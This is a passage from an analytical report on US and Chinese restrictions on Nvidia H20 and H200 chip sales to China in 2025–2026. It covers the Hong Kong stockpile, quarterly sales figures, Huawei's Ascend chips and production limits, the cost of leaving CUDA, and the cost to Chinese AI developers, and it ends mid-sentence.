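Hong Kong was also already equipped to handle the trade, with warehouses, freight links and traders who had long experience of clearing chips for the mainland. According to The Next Web, more than half of China's chip imports pass through the city, worth about $124 billion between January and May.

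The difficulty is running the chips once they arrive. Hong Kong has about 581 megawatts of installed data-centre capacity, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026), and each H200 draws about 700 watts. The 10,000 chips that one company received would need 7 megawatts, which is manageable. A full American allowance is another matter:

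75,000 chips × 700 watts = 52.5 megawatts

That is about 9% of the territory's capacity for a single customer, not counting the rest of the server or the cooling. Hong Kong's banks, telecommunications firms and cloud services already use much of the capacity, and land for new buildings is scarce. A person familiar with the situation told the Financial Times that everyone needed the chips but "struggles to find a way to use them in Hong Kong", and hoped that Beijing would gradually relax its control.

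The Hong Kong route does not avoid American rules either. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department clarified that companies headquartered in China need licences for advanced chips wherever they install them, so an H200 bound for Hong Kong also needs an American licence. In mid-November Washington issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia computing power in third countries, which closed off one alternative to Hong Kong.

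### The Hong Kong stockpile

H200s piled up in warehouses because there was limited space to run them and no permission to move them. In early November 2026, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing had still not approved imports on a large scale. The Hong Kong government, MIIT, the NDRC and Nvidia did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment.

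The number is plausible but high. AMD accounted for at least 225,000 of the chips that Washington had licensed by May, which leaves at most about 655,000 for Nvidia. Unless Nvidia received more licences over the summer, the stockpile would have contained nearly every chip the company could legally send. Kessler said in mid-July that only a trivial number had reached the mainland or Hong Kong, so if he and Reuters' sources were both right, almost all 600,000 arrived in less than four months. In August the Financial Times put Nvidia's stock of H200s, mostly meant for Chinese customers, at about 500,000. Nvidia would therefore already have had most of the chips it needed to send, which makes such fast delivery more plausible.

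Nvidia or its distributors probably still owned most of the 600,000 H200s. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion from these sales in the quarter to 25 October, enough to pay for fewer than 90,000 H200s at $27,000 each. All 600,000 would cost about $16 billion. Few Chinese companies would want to pay for chips they could not bring home and had little room to run in Hong Kong. Running all 600,000 there would take 420 megawatts for the chips alone, nearly three-quarters of the territory's data-centre capacity.

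## How far purchases fell

In the quarter to 26 October 2025, the CAC summoned Nvidia and officials put pressure on its customers. Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s that quarter, down from $4.6 billion two quarters earlier. Most of the fall came before Beijing's campaign, because the US ban had already ended H20 sales to China. After Washington began issuing licences, Chinese officials helped keep sales near zero.

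### Sales quarter by quarter

Nvidia's fiscal year runs almost a year ahead of the calendar, so its third quarter of fiscal 2026 ended in October 2025. The table uses calendar dates and covers the data-centre chips that needed a US licence, first the H20 and later the H200.

| Quarter ending | Sales to China | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion (H20, before the US ban) | 11.8% |
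| 27 July 2025 | none (H20) | 0% |
| 26 October 2025 | at most about $50 million (H20) | 0.1% |
| 25 January 2026 | Nvidia expected none | – |
| 26 April 2026 | none by early March, according to US officials | – |
| 26 July 2026 | under $890 million (H200) | under 1% |
| 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion (licensed Hopper chips) | 2.2% |

Nvidia sold no H20 chips to China in the quarter to July 2025. In Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Colette Kress told investors that the company had sold about $650 million of the chips to a customer outside China. Some came from stock that Nvidia had already written down, and Fortune noted that this added $180 million to Nvidia's results.

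Nvidia still had other data-centre business in China. Kress put the country's share of data-centre revenue that quarter at a low single-digit percentage. Total data-centre revenue was about $41 billion, so China probably brought in between $400 million and $1.2 billion without any H20 sales. Networking equipment, which Nvidia counts as data-centre revenue, is a likely source.

The $50 million figure for the following quarter comes from Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Kress gave it as total H20 sales and did not identify the buyers, so H20 sales to China were at most $50 million.

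Sales probably stayed close to zero through the winter. In its forecast for the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia assumed no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, and Washington did not grant its first H200 licences until February.

The H200 appears in Nvidia's accounts that summer. Shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of the quarter's $89 billion in data-centre revenue, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). At $27,000 a chip, that is at most 33,000 H200s. The number may have been far lower, since the American official in charge of export licensing called the quantity "trivial" in mid-July.

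Sales then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October 2026, about half the H20 figure from early 2025. They mattered much less to Nvidia by then, because its data-centre revenue had grown from $39.1 billion to $107.6 billion, according to Nvidia. Reported deliveries to the mainland may not account for all of the $2.4 billion, so some of it may have come from chips that buyers accepted in Hong Kong.

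### The American ban and the Chinese guidance

The US ban had the largest effect. By late April 2025, Nvidia had been unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20s, and it told investors to expect a further loss of about $8 billion in H20 revenue in the next quarter. Chinese officials cannot have caused any of that loss, because without a licence Nvidia could not sell the chips to China regardless of demand.

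The $8 billion is Nvidia's forecast, and it may overstate normal demand. Chinese firms had good reason to buy early in 2025 if they expected Washington to cut off their supply, and a firm that stocked up in March would have needed fewer chips in June.

Slow licensing explains part of the fall in purchases. The US government began reviewing applications only in late July, and the first licences came nearly two weeks into Nvidia's new quarter. By 27 August a small number of Chinese customers had licences, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. The unwritten 15% revenue share may have added to the delay. These problems could account for the lack of shipments in August, but they are a poor explanation for September and October, when Nvidia had licences and unsold H20s.

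In August, Kress said Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that quarter if "geopolitical issues" eased, and more if customers ordered more. It sold about $50 million, or 1% to 2.5% of what she had said was possible. In November, Kress said that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" and blamed geopolitics and an "increasingly competitive market in China".

So the missing sales came to between $2 billion and $5 billion, mainly because buyers held back, as one would expect if they were following official guidance. But Kress's second reason, competition, is also plausible. The H20 was an ageing design by then, some firms still had chips they had bought in the spring, and Chinese chipmakers were offering alternatives. Buyers may also have worried that the US government would change its policy again.

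The guidance was probably the most important of these causes. According to press reports that summer, some firms planned to cut their orders after officials questioned them, though the big companies still wanted Nvidia's chips. It's impossible to tell from sales figures alone whether a manager obeyed the CAC or had found a better chip. Even if the guidance caused the entire shortfall, Beijing's campaign cost Nvidia less that quarter than the American ban had the quarter before, by Nvidia's own estimates.

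Sales of the RTX Pro 6000D are harder to measure because Kress gave no figure for the card in the prepared remarks on either call. Sales had barely started when the CAC told companies to cancel their orders, and demand was reportedly lukewarm even before then. Even without the order, Nvidia would have sold far less of this card than it had once sold of the H20.

### The end of Hopper shipments

On 17 November 2026, Kress, then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China. According to AsiaOne, Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent.

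The statement that shipments had stopped was the important news. Kress also left China out of Nvidia's revenue forecast, but Nvidia had done the same in August and then sold $2.4 billion of Hopper chips there in the quarter that forecast covered.

Beijing's refusal to approve large imports is the best-documented obstacle. About 600,000 H200s were already waiting in Hong Kong, so Nvidia had little reason to send more. But the refusal does not fully explain the halt, because Chinese officials had been admitting smaller batches, which Nvidia could presumably have kept supplying.

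Nvidia also had commercial reasons to lose interest. Kress had said in August that Hopper shipments were lowering the company's profit margin, and that it expected to be short of supply until at least the end of its next fiscal year, in early 2028. Nvidia would earn more by using its factory slots and memory to make newer chips for American customers. That gave it a good reason to stop making H200s, but less reason to stop delivering those already finished.

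The timing also suggests a change inside the company. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied Washington for months to allow the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". The board also set up a committee to oversee national security risks and compliance with export controls. *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reported that George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, expected Nvidia to become stricter to avoid more accusations of being too close to China.

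Huang returned on 23 November. Two days later, Kok and colleagues still described access to Nvidia's chips inside China as uncertain. Nvidia's own caution may have contributed to the halt, so the halt is poor evidence of how closely Chinese companies were following Beijing's instructions.

### Orders for workstation cards

While H200s sat in warehouses, Chinese companies bought weaker Nvidia cards. China Money Network reported in October 2026 that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had been buying two workstation cards, the RTX Pro 6000D and the RTX Pro 5000, for simpler AI work. The CAC had told ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D in September 2025.

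If the report is right, the September 2025 order had lapsed in practice. The CAC does not appear to have announced that it had withdrawn the order, so it is unclear whether officials approved the purchases or let them happen. The evidence is also thin, since the article is a second-hand summary and gives no unit or sales figures for either model. But the purchases make sense, because a card that looked unattractive in 2025, when companies hoped for H20s, was worth having once computing power became scarce.

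ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million of the newer RTX Pro 5500 cards at about $11,400 each, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Their 2025 orders for the RTX Pro 6000D had been in the tens of thousands. Orders for the RTX Pro 5500 from all Chinese customers exceeded six million, which would cost more than $68 billion at the same price.

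These orders say more about how badly companies wanted chips than about how many they would get. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia had told its partners to expect only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for:

5% to 10% of 6 million cards = 300,000 to 600,000 cards, or $3.4 billion to $6.8 billion

Another source said Nvidia could make no more than three million of the cards in 2027 for the whole world. Even if all of them went to China, half the Chinese orders would remain unfilled. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026), a less direct source, reported that buyers expected only tens of thousands of cards by early 2027, about 1% of the total. The two estimates are compatible if deliveries start slowly and speed up later in the year.

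Shortages also inflate orders. A company that needs 50,000 cards but expects to receive a tenth of its order has reason to ask for 500,000. Nobody may have intended to pay for some of the six million cards, so the headline value of $35 billion is a poor guide to future sales.

Reports suggest that Chinese regulators were moving toward approving the purchases but had not published a decision. MIIT had signalled approval in September, but China Money Network reported in mid-October that officials were still examining whether the companies needed the cards. A week later, Reuters's sources said the main obstacle was Nvidia's production capacity.

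American export rules helped create the rush. Washington barred sales of Nvidia's B300 data-centre chip to China and reviewed H200 exports case by case, so the RTX Pro 5500 was among the strongest Nvidia products a Chinese company could still hope to buy. Nvidia blamed "outdated" curbs (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*). Beijing's limits on the H200 must have contributed too, because companies would have had less use for workstation cards if they could have imported all the H200s they had licences for.

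The US rule of November 2026 on rented computing did not target these orders, since companies in China were buying the cards outright. If anything, it gave those companies another reason to want the cards. Washington does not appear to have restricted the RTX Pro 5500 itself by early December.

### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

Huang has said that American restrictions cut Nvidia's share of China's market for AI data-centre chips from a near monopoly to effectively nothing. But Sigrid Wang, an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research, told Kok and colleagues that Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025. They probably measured different things, so both can be right.

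One difference between the figures is the period they cover, but that cannot easily explain the whole gap. Huang was describing where Nvidia ended up, while Wang's figure covers a whole year, including the months before the April ban when Nvidia was selling billions of dollars' worth of H20s. If Chinese companies had spread their purchases evenly over 2025, and Nvidia had held the entire market until 9 April and none of it afterwards, its share for the year would have been 27%. To reach 55%, companies would have had to make more than half of the year's purchases in the first fourteen weeks. Companies did some stockpiling, but that would be an extreme amount.

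The two figures probably also cover different products. Huang spoke of data-centre chips, while Wang spoke of AI chips, which could include gaming and workstation cards that companies used for AI. If Wang measured share by the number of chips rather than their dollar value, a cheap card would count as much as an H20, and Nvidia's share would look larger. The count might also include smuggled chips, which do not appear in Nvidia's accounts as sales to China.

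Nvidia's revenue supports the idea that Wang counted more than H20s. The company reported at most $4.65 billion of H20 sales to China between late January and late October 2025. If that were 55% of the market, the total would be about $8.5 billion, leaving less than $4 billion for Huawei, AMD and every other supplier. Adding the H20s that Nvidia sold in early January would raise the total somewhat, but it would still look small for a country whose companies ordered about $54 billion of H200s within weeks of Trump's announcement that December.

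"Effectively nothing" fairly describes the market for the H20 and its successors in Chinese data centres from the ban until the summer of 2026. It was out of date by October 2026, when Nvidia was finishing a quarter with $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China. Huang also blamed American restrictions alone, which suited his lobbying of Washington to relax them. But in the autumn of 2025, Nvidia had American licences and its Chinese customers still placed almost no orders.

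## Whether Chinese chips could take Nvidia's place

As Chinese officials stepped up the campaign in the autumn of 2025, they concluded that domestic chips had caught up with the ones Nvidia designed for China. The Financial Times reported this conclusion but did not name the chips the officials had compared, and the officials published no tests. The officials were roughly right about the hardware of Huawei's best chip. But Huawei's software was much worse than Nvidia's, and Chinese companies could not make enough chips to meet demand.

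### Huawei's Ascend 910C and the H20

The Ascend 910C was Huawei's most capable AI chip in 2025. Its two dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, share eight stacks of memory, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The research group Epoch AI lists its memory as 128 gigabytes and estimates its bandwidth at 3.2 terabytes a second by comparing it with a later Huawei chip.

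Epoch AI's production estimates also imply a figure for the chip's arithmetic power. The group expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, with the combined power of 880,000 H100s. About 1.07 million of them belong to the newer 950 series, at roughly half an H100 each, and the other 430,000 are 910Cs. Each 910C therefore has

(880,000 − 1,070,000 × 0.505) ÷ 430,000 ≈ 0.79

of an H100's power, or about 780 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That is more than five times the H20's rate.

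| | H20 | RTX Pro 6000D | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950DT | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic power (H100 = 1) | 0.15 | not published | about 0.79 | about 0.5 | 1 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 84 GB | 128 GB | up to 144 GB | 141 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | about 1.4 TB/s | 3.2 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s | 4.8 TB/s |
| Link to other chips, each way | 450 GB/s | none | 400 GB/s | 1,000 GB/s, into a shared network | 450 GB/s |
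| Ceiling for one user, 70 GB model | 57 tokens/s | about 20 tokens/s | 46 tokens/s | 57 tokens/s | 69 tokens/s |

The link speeds for the H20 and H200 are half of Nvidia's advertised 900 gigabytes a second, because Nvidia adds sending and receiving together.

For a single user, the H20 generates text about a quarter faster than the 910C. With more users the 910C overtakes it, because the H20 can't generate more than about 2,100 tokens a second in total. A 910C could reach that total with about 46 users. If it doubles its speed at 8 bits, as Nvidia's chips do, it could reach about 11,000 tokens a second with more users and read a 2,000-token prompt in under a fifth of a second, compared with nearly a second on the H20.

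The officials had an even better case against the RTX Pro 6000D. The 910C has more than twice the card's memory bandwidth and can connect directly to other chips, which the card cannot do. Chinese companies avoided the card in 2025 because they thought it cost too much for its performance, according to Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*. Its price in China later doubled, after Nvidia stopped making it and computing power became scarce.

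These are theoretical peaks, and the 910C probably falls further short of its peak than the H20 does. Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, puts the 910C at 60% to 70% of an H100's performance when running language models, but does not say who made the estimate. SemiAnalysis had found the H20 more than 20% faster than the H100 at that work. If both are right, the 910C has only 50% to 60% of the H20's performance, although the two comparisons may have used different models or numbers of users.

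Part of the problem is that the 910C does not directly support FP8, a compact 8-bit number format that many recent models use. Engineers can convert a model to 8-bit whole numbers, which *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* describes as about equally efficient. Wccftech calls Huawei's translation tool for FP8 suboptimal. Either way, engineers have to convert the model and check that it still gives good answers.

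*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a September 2025 SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, describes the H20 as arguably comparable to the 910C, but with far better software. That seems a fair assessment of the officials' claim. A company could replace an H20 with a 910C to run a finished model if it had the engineers to make the switch.

Chinese firms other than Huawei also had chips in commercial use. Gordon reported that China Unicom, a state-owned telecoms company, agreed to put Alibaba's chips in one of its data centres the same week that the CAC ordered companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D. Patel and colleagues found that Cambricon's chip was popular, especially with ByteDance. Such orders are reasonable evidence that the chips worked for some tasks, but not that they equalled the H20.

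### Why matching the H20 was a low bar

A Chinese chip could match the H20 and still be far weaker than the H200, which the German think tank MERICS describes as more than six times as powerful as the H20. The autumn 2025 comparison with the H20 was out of date once Chinese companies had a chance of buying H200s.

On paper, Huawei's 910C has 79% of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200 and two-thirds of its memory bandwidth. But the 910C relied partly on foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown that found dies from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled many of these parts and could not easily get more.

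The 910C's successor, the Ascend 950, uses fewer foreign parts. It has less arithmetic power than the 910C because Huawei cut the area of each die from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did this because it now depends on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and smaller dies are easier to make without defects. The 950DT version has the same memory bandwidth as the H20 and over three times its arithmetic power, so it would support the officials' claim well. Huawei planned to release it in the last quarter of 2026, a year after the officials made the claim.

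The 950DT could also be a reasonable buy. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000, while Chinese companies expected to pay about $27,000 for an H200. At those prices, the 950DT offers slightly more memory bandwidth per dollar, but the H200 offers about 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes its CloudMatrix 384 system, which joins 384 910C chips in 48 servers. Nvidia's comparable system has 72 chips. According to *China’s AI Chip Industry Takes Root*, Huawei's system can rival the performance of Nvidia's but uses about five times as many chips and much more energy. Needing more chips is a serious drawback because Huawei already cannot make enough of them.

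### What limits output

To make an AI chip, a factory prints dies on a disc of silicon called a wafer, cuts them out and tests them. The working dies are then packaged with memory. Output therefore depends on how many wafers the factory can process, how many dies work (the yield), and how much memory is available.

Yield falls quickly as dies get bigger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model with defects scattered at random, the yield is

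yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

If, for illustration, 40% of Huawei's 665-square-millimetre dies worked, about 58% of its 400-square-millimetre dies would. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer. Huawei might therefore accept a weaker chip to get more working chips from each wafer.

In 2024 and 2025, Huawei relied on more than 2.9 million dies that TSMC had made for it in violation of US export controls, according to Patel and colleagues. Each Huawei 910C chip needs two dies. Patel and colleagues expected this supply to run out by mid-2026, but thought SMIC would be ready to replace it. They estimated that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, and that Huawei would need at most 20,000 to make millions of dies.

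Patel and colleagues expected high-bandwidth memory to be the main limit on Chinese AI chip production. On 2 December 2024 Washington restricted exports of all but older types to China, but gave sellers until the end of the month to comply. Samsung shipped seven million stacks in that time. China's total stock came to about 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Patel and colleagues wrote that in trade talks Beijing asked Washington to relax its controls on this memory but did not ask for more access to TSMC. This suggests that Chinese officials saw the same bottleneck.

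Patel and colleagues predicted that, without smuggling, Huawei would make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025. They expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about two million stacks of high-bandwidth memory, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. That estimate has held up well. Epoch AI thinks Chinese memory will supply about 240,000 Ascend chips. But Huawei's total production rose because it used up its foreign stacks and designed another chip, the 950PR, which probably doesn't use high-bandwidth memory.

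Epoch AI expects the 950PR to account for 750,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026. Huawei designed it to process prompts, which is limited mainly by arithmetic speed, so it can use the slower memory that Patel and colleagues had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models. The chip is much less useful for generating answers because its memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes a second, only slightly higher than the RTX Pro 6000D's.

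Smaller Chinese chipmakers may face a different limit, which is access to advanced factories. The government coordinates this access, with Huawei first in line and Cambricon and Alibaba behind it, according to the consultancy Sinolytics. A company further down the list could have memory and customers but no factory time. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* also lists advanced packaging as a severe constraint.

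### How many chips Chinese companies made

Estimates for 2025 agree closely on Huawei. Those for 2026 vary widely, partly because analysts count different things.

| Source | What it counts | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | Huawei Ascends | 805,000 | under 1 million without more foreign memory |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Huawei Ascends | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| BTW Media | Accelerators from all Chinese vendors | 1.65 million | – |
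| DIGITIMES | High-end accelerators for data centres from Chinese vendors | about 900,000 (implied) | 2.123 million |
| China Money Network, October 2026 | Supply from Chinese companies, including chips made abroad | – | 3.5 million |

BTW Media estimates that Huawei shipped 812,000 cards in 2025, followed by Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with 265,000 and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin with about 116,000 each. It puts Nvidia's shipments at 2.2 million cards, or 55% of the Chinese market. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research quoted the same share, so her figure almost certainly counts cards rather than revenue.

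The Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expects Chinese vendors to ship 136% more high-end accelerators in 2026 than in 2025. China Money Network gives the highest figure, 3.5 million chips, including around a million made outside China. It compares this with estimated demand of more than five million.

The 3.5 million figure looks optimistic given shipments in the first half of the year. The research firm IDC counted about two million accelerators shipped in China between January and June, including 678,000 from Nvidia, according to AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), citing Reuters. All other companies, including AMD, shipped about 1.33 million. To reach 3.5 million for the year, Chinese companies would have to ship at least 2.17 million in the second half, over 60% more than in the first.

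In autumn 2025 the Financial Times reported that China aimed to triple its production of advanced chips in 2026. Tripling BTW Media's figure of 1.65 million chips would give 4.95 million. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA and AMD Could Fall to 10% of China AI Chip Market* cites earlier estimates of about five million but puts growth in high-end chips at about 83%. China Money Network reports that output more than doubled. IDC found that Huawei's first-half shipments rose 86%. So China seems to have roughly doubled production, which is well short of the goal.

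Huawei's computing power is expected to grow more slowly than the number of chips it ships in 2026, because so many of the new chips are the weaker 950s. Patel and colleagues counted 653,000 910Cs among Huawei's 2025 shipments. Each has 0.79 times the computing power of an Nvidia H100, so together they equal about 516,000 H100s. Huawei is expected to ship the equivalent of 880,000 H100s in 2026, at most 1.7 times its 2025 total. Epoch AI estimates that this is less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship worldwide that year.

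*Why China Doesn’t Want to Buy More Nvidia Chips*, an article by Liu in The Information written three years after the first US restrictions, predicted that China would have more AI chips than its companies needed for the next five years. If officials believed this too, they would have seen little harm in turning away the H20. By September 2026 even state media were describing a shortage. People's Daily Online's *演算能力に注文殺到！ 川上から川下まで供給が需要に追いつかない状態* (2026) reported in its title that supply could not keep up with demand at any stage of production.

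Chinese chipmakers can hold a high market share despite this shortage. TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) forecast that domestic chips would take nearly 90% of China's high-end market in 2026, largely because Nvidia's best products could not enter it. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia gaming and workstation cards to fill gaps, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year*. Analysts who leave out these cards will get a much lower share for Nvidia than IDC's 34%.

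### The cost of leaving CUDA

Nvidia's software platform, CUDA, is the main reason a company cannot simply replace an H20 with a Huawei Ascend chip. AI engineers rely on libraries of small programs, called kernels, that do common calculations quickly on a particular chip. They also rely on tools that divide work among thousands of chips, move data between them and find faults. Most Chinese developers have built all of this around CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, dates from 2018 but is far less mature.

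A developer that switches has to replace or rewrite its custom kernels, tune them for the new chip, and check that the results are still accurate. *Beijing Wants Nvidia Out But China's AI Developers Aren't Ready* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, quotes one researcher's estimate that moving to Ascend adds at least 50% to a project's time and expense. This is one person's estimate and won't hold for every project, and the added time and expense should be much lower after a developer's first project.

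Switching is easier for inference than for training. A company serving a finished model can adapt it to a new chip once and then run it for months, and it doesn't have to use the kind of chip that trained the model. Patel and colleagues point out that the American company Anthropic offers Claude 4 on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. In training, researchers keep changing the code, and large numbers of chips must work together for weeks. A fault that would briefly inconvenience one user during inference could stop an entire training run.

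Poor software can outweigh a big advantage in hardware if it makes training runs keep failing. When runs do finish, even very inefficient software should leave the 910C ahead of the H20 in training, because the 910C would need only 19% of its peak speed to match an H20 running at its theoretical maximum.

### DeepSeek's experience with Ascend

DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, apparently had this problem in 2025. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its planned R2 model on Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues independently wrote that Huawei's chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model and that DeepSeek could not get acceptable performance from them. Neither account comes from DeepSeek.

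DeepSeek kept working with domestic hardware. In the summer of 2025 it released an upgrade to its V3 model adapted to the next generation of Chinese chips, according to The Japan Times (2025). In 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* listed DeepSeek's V4 model among the factors reshaping China's AI hardware market.

By September 2026, DeepSeek reportedly planned to install 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia (Hart, 2026, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*). That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so delivery would probably take well into 2027. The 160,000 chips would have the arithmetic power of about 81,000 H100s.

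The plan is good evidence that DeepSeek trusts Huawei's chips for serving models, but not that it has solved its training problem, since the 950DT's fast memory is most useful for generating text. In July 2026 Nvidia still dominated the training of China's most advanced models, according to Li's *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (2026). That December, Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* summarised a Chinese brokerage report that still called training a major challenge.

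### State support and the infant-industry argument

Beijing also gave domestic chipmakers more customers. In December 2025 it moved to increase the public sector's purchases of Chinese chips, which could be worth billions of dollars to local companies, according to Business Standard. The government later planned to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centres over five years, with domestic companies supplying at least 80% of core technologies such as chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2026).

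These measures raise demand for Chinese chips, but Chinese chipmakers already had enough demand. Funding memory factories does more to relieve the shortage. According to Patel and colleagues, a state investment fund put $2 billion into the memory maker CXMT.

The economic case for keeping out the H20 is a form of the infant-industry argument, which economists have long used to defend temporary protection. A new industry makes worse products because it has had less practice, and it gets little practice because customers prefer foreign products. If the government guarantees it customers for a few years, companies can spend the revenue on better designs, factories can learn to raise their yields, and engineers can fix the faults that customers find.

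Chinese chipmakers earned more in 2026. Li (2026) reports in *Cambricon AI chip revenue doubles as China demand surges* that Cambricon's revenue rose 108% in the first half of the year to 6 billion yuan, about $890 million, with a gross margin near 55%. Revenue at the much smaller Biren grew nearly 21-fold. Huawei expected $12 billion from AI chips for the year, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders it had already received.

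Even without the campaign, Chinese companies could sell all the chips they made. Huawei had enough dies to make more than 805,000 Ascends in 2025, but its memory supply limited production. When officials persuaded a company not to buy an H20 that autumn, Huawei had no spare chip to sell it instead, so the company had less computing power.

This objection is weaker for later years, because a memory maker has to decide on a new factory long before it can sell that factory's output. CXMT's capacity for high-bandwidth memory could grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028, according to SemiAnalysis forecasts that Epoch AI uses. A protected market makes that investment safer. But CXMT had reason to expect strong demand even without Beijing's block on the H20, because memory was scarce worldwide and Washington had already shown that it could cut off Nvidia's chips.

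Protection is easier to justify for software. Huawei's CANN software will improve fastest if demanding customers use it and report problems, but Epoch AI notes that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. Guaranteed orders can give CANN more of those users. Beijing's policy in the summer of 2026 did this only in part, because officials steered inference to domestic chips but reserved H200s for training, which is harder.

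American restrictions also create captive customers for Chinese chipmakers. In December 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese suppliers after Washington tightened its rules on remote access to chips, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance move part of 2027 Nvidia budgets* (2026), which relays Reuters. Chinese chipmakers would probably have won many of their new orders even if Beijing had not discouraged companies from buying the H20.

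## What the campaign cost Chinese AI developers

Beijing's restrictions deprived Chinese AI developers of the computing power they would otherwise have bought, minus whatever they obtained instead. The loss from restricting the H20 was small for training models but potentially large for running them. For the H200, the loss was large for both, and it grew in November 2026, when Washington restricted the overseas data centres where Chinese firms had been renting Nvidia chips.

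### Why the cost is hard to measure

Nvidia's sales figures cannot give the answer, because several limits applied at once. A firm could install an Nvidia chip only if Washington licensed the sale, Nvidia had the chip, Beijing allowed the purchase and the firm wanted to pay for it:

chips obtained = smallest of (US licences, Nvidia's supply, Beijing's permission, the firm's demand)

Beijing's restrictions affected Chinese developers only when nothing else limited their chip purchases more tightly. From April to July 2025 the restrictions had almost no effect, since the US ban had already stopped H20 sales. They mattered in September and October, when Nvidia had export licences and unsold H20s. The January 2026 block on the H200 did little harm at first, because Washington didn't license sales to any named buyers until February.

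By June, about ten Chinese companies had American approval to buy H200s but had received none because Chinese officials discouraged the sales, according to a Reuters report cited in eWeek's *ByteDance AI Chip Shift Tests US Export Controls in China*. Then in mid-November, Nvidia stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips. Beijing could still release the chips waiting in Hong Kong but could no longer count on getting more.

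Demand is the hardest of the four to estimate, because nobody can observe what firms would have ordered if officials had not contacted them. The estimates below assume a number of chips and also give the result for half that number.

### One million H20s

Suppose that without Beijing's pressure Chinese firms would have bought one million more H20s. That is about a year's normal trade. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, mostly H800s and H20s. Before the US ban, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others were waiting for more than 1.3 million H20s, worth over $16 billion, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favours strict export controls.

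A million H20s is probably too many for the months after August 2025. The pending orders averaged about $12,300 a chip. At that price, the $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s that Nvidia thought it could ship in the quarter to October 2025 would be 160,000 to 410,000 chips. Even at the higher rate, Nvidia would have needed more than seven months to deliver a million. From December, firms could also hope for the much better H200.

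The estimate also assumes that Washington would have licensed every sale, that firms had the buildings and power to run the chips, and that they got no extra Chinese chips in place of the H20s. The last assumption is reasonable for the country as a whole, because Huawei's output was limited and a firm that gave up H20s could get more of it only by making another firm wait. The Institute for Progress paper *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) likewise predicted that American chips would add to China's supply without displacing domestic ones.

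Analysts often express a mixed stock of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same arithmetic power. By that measure the loss is modest:

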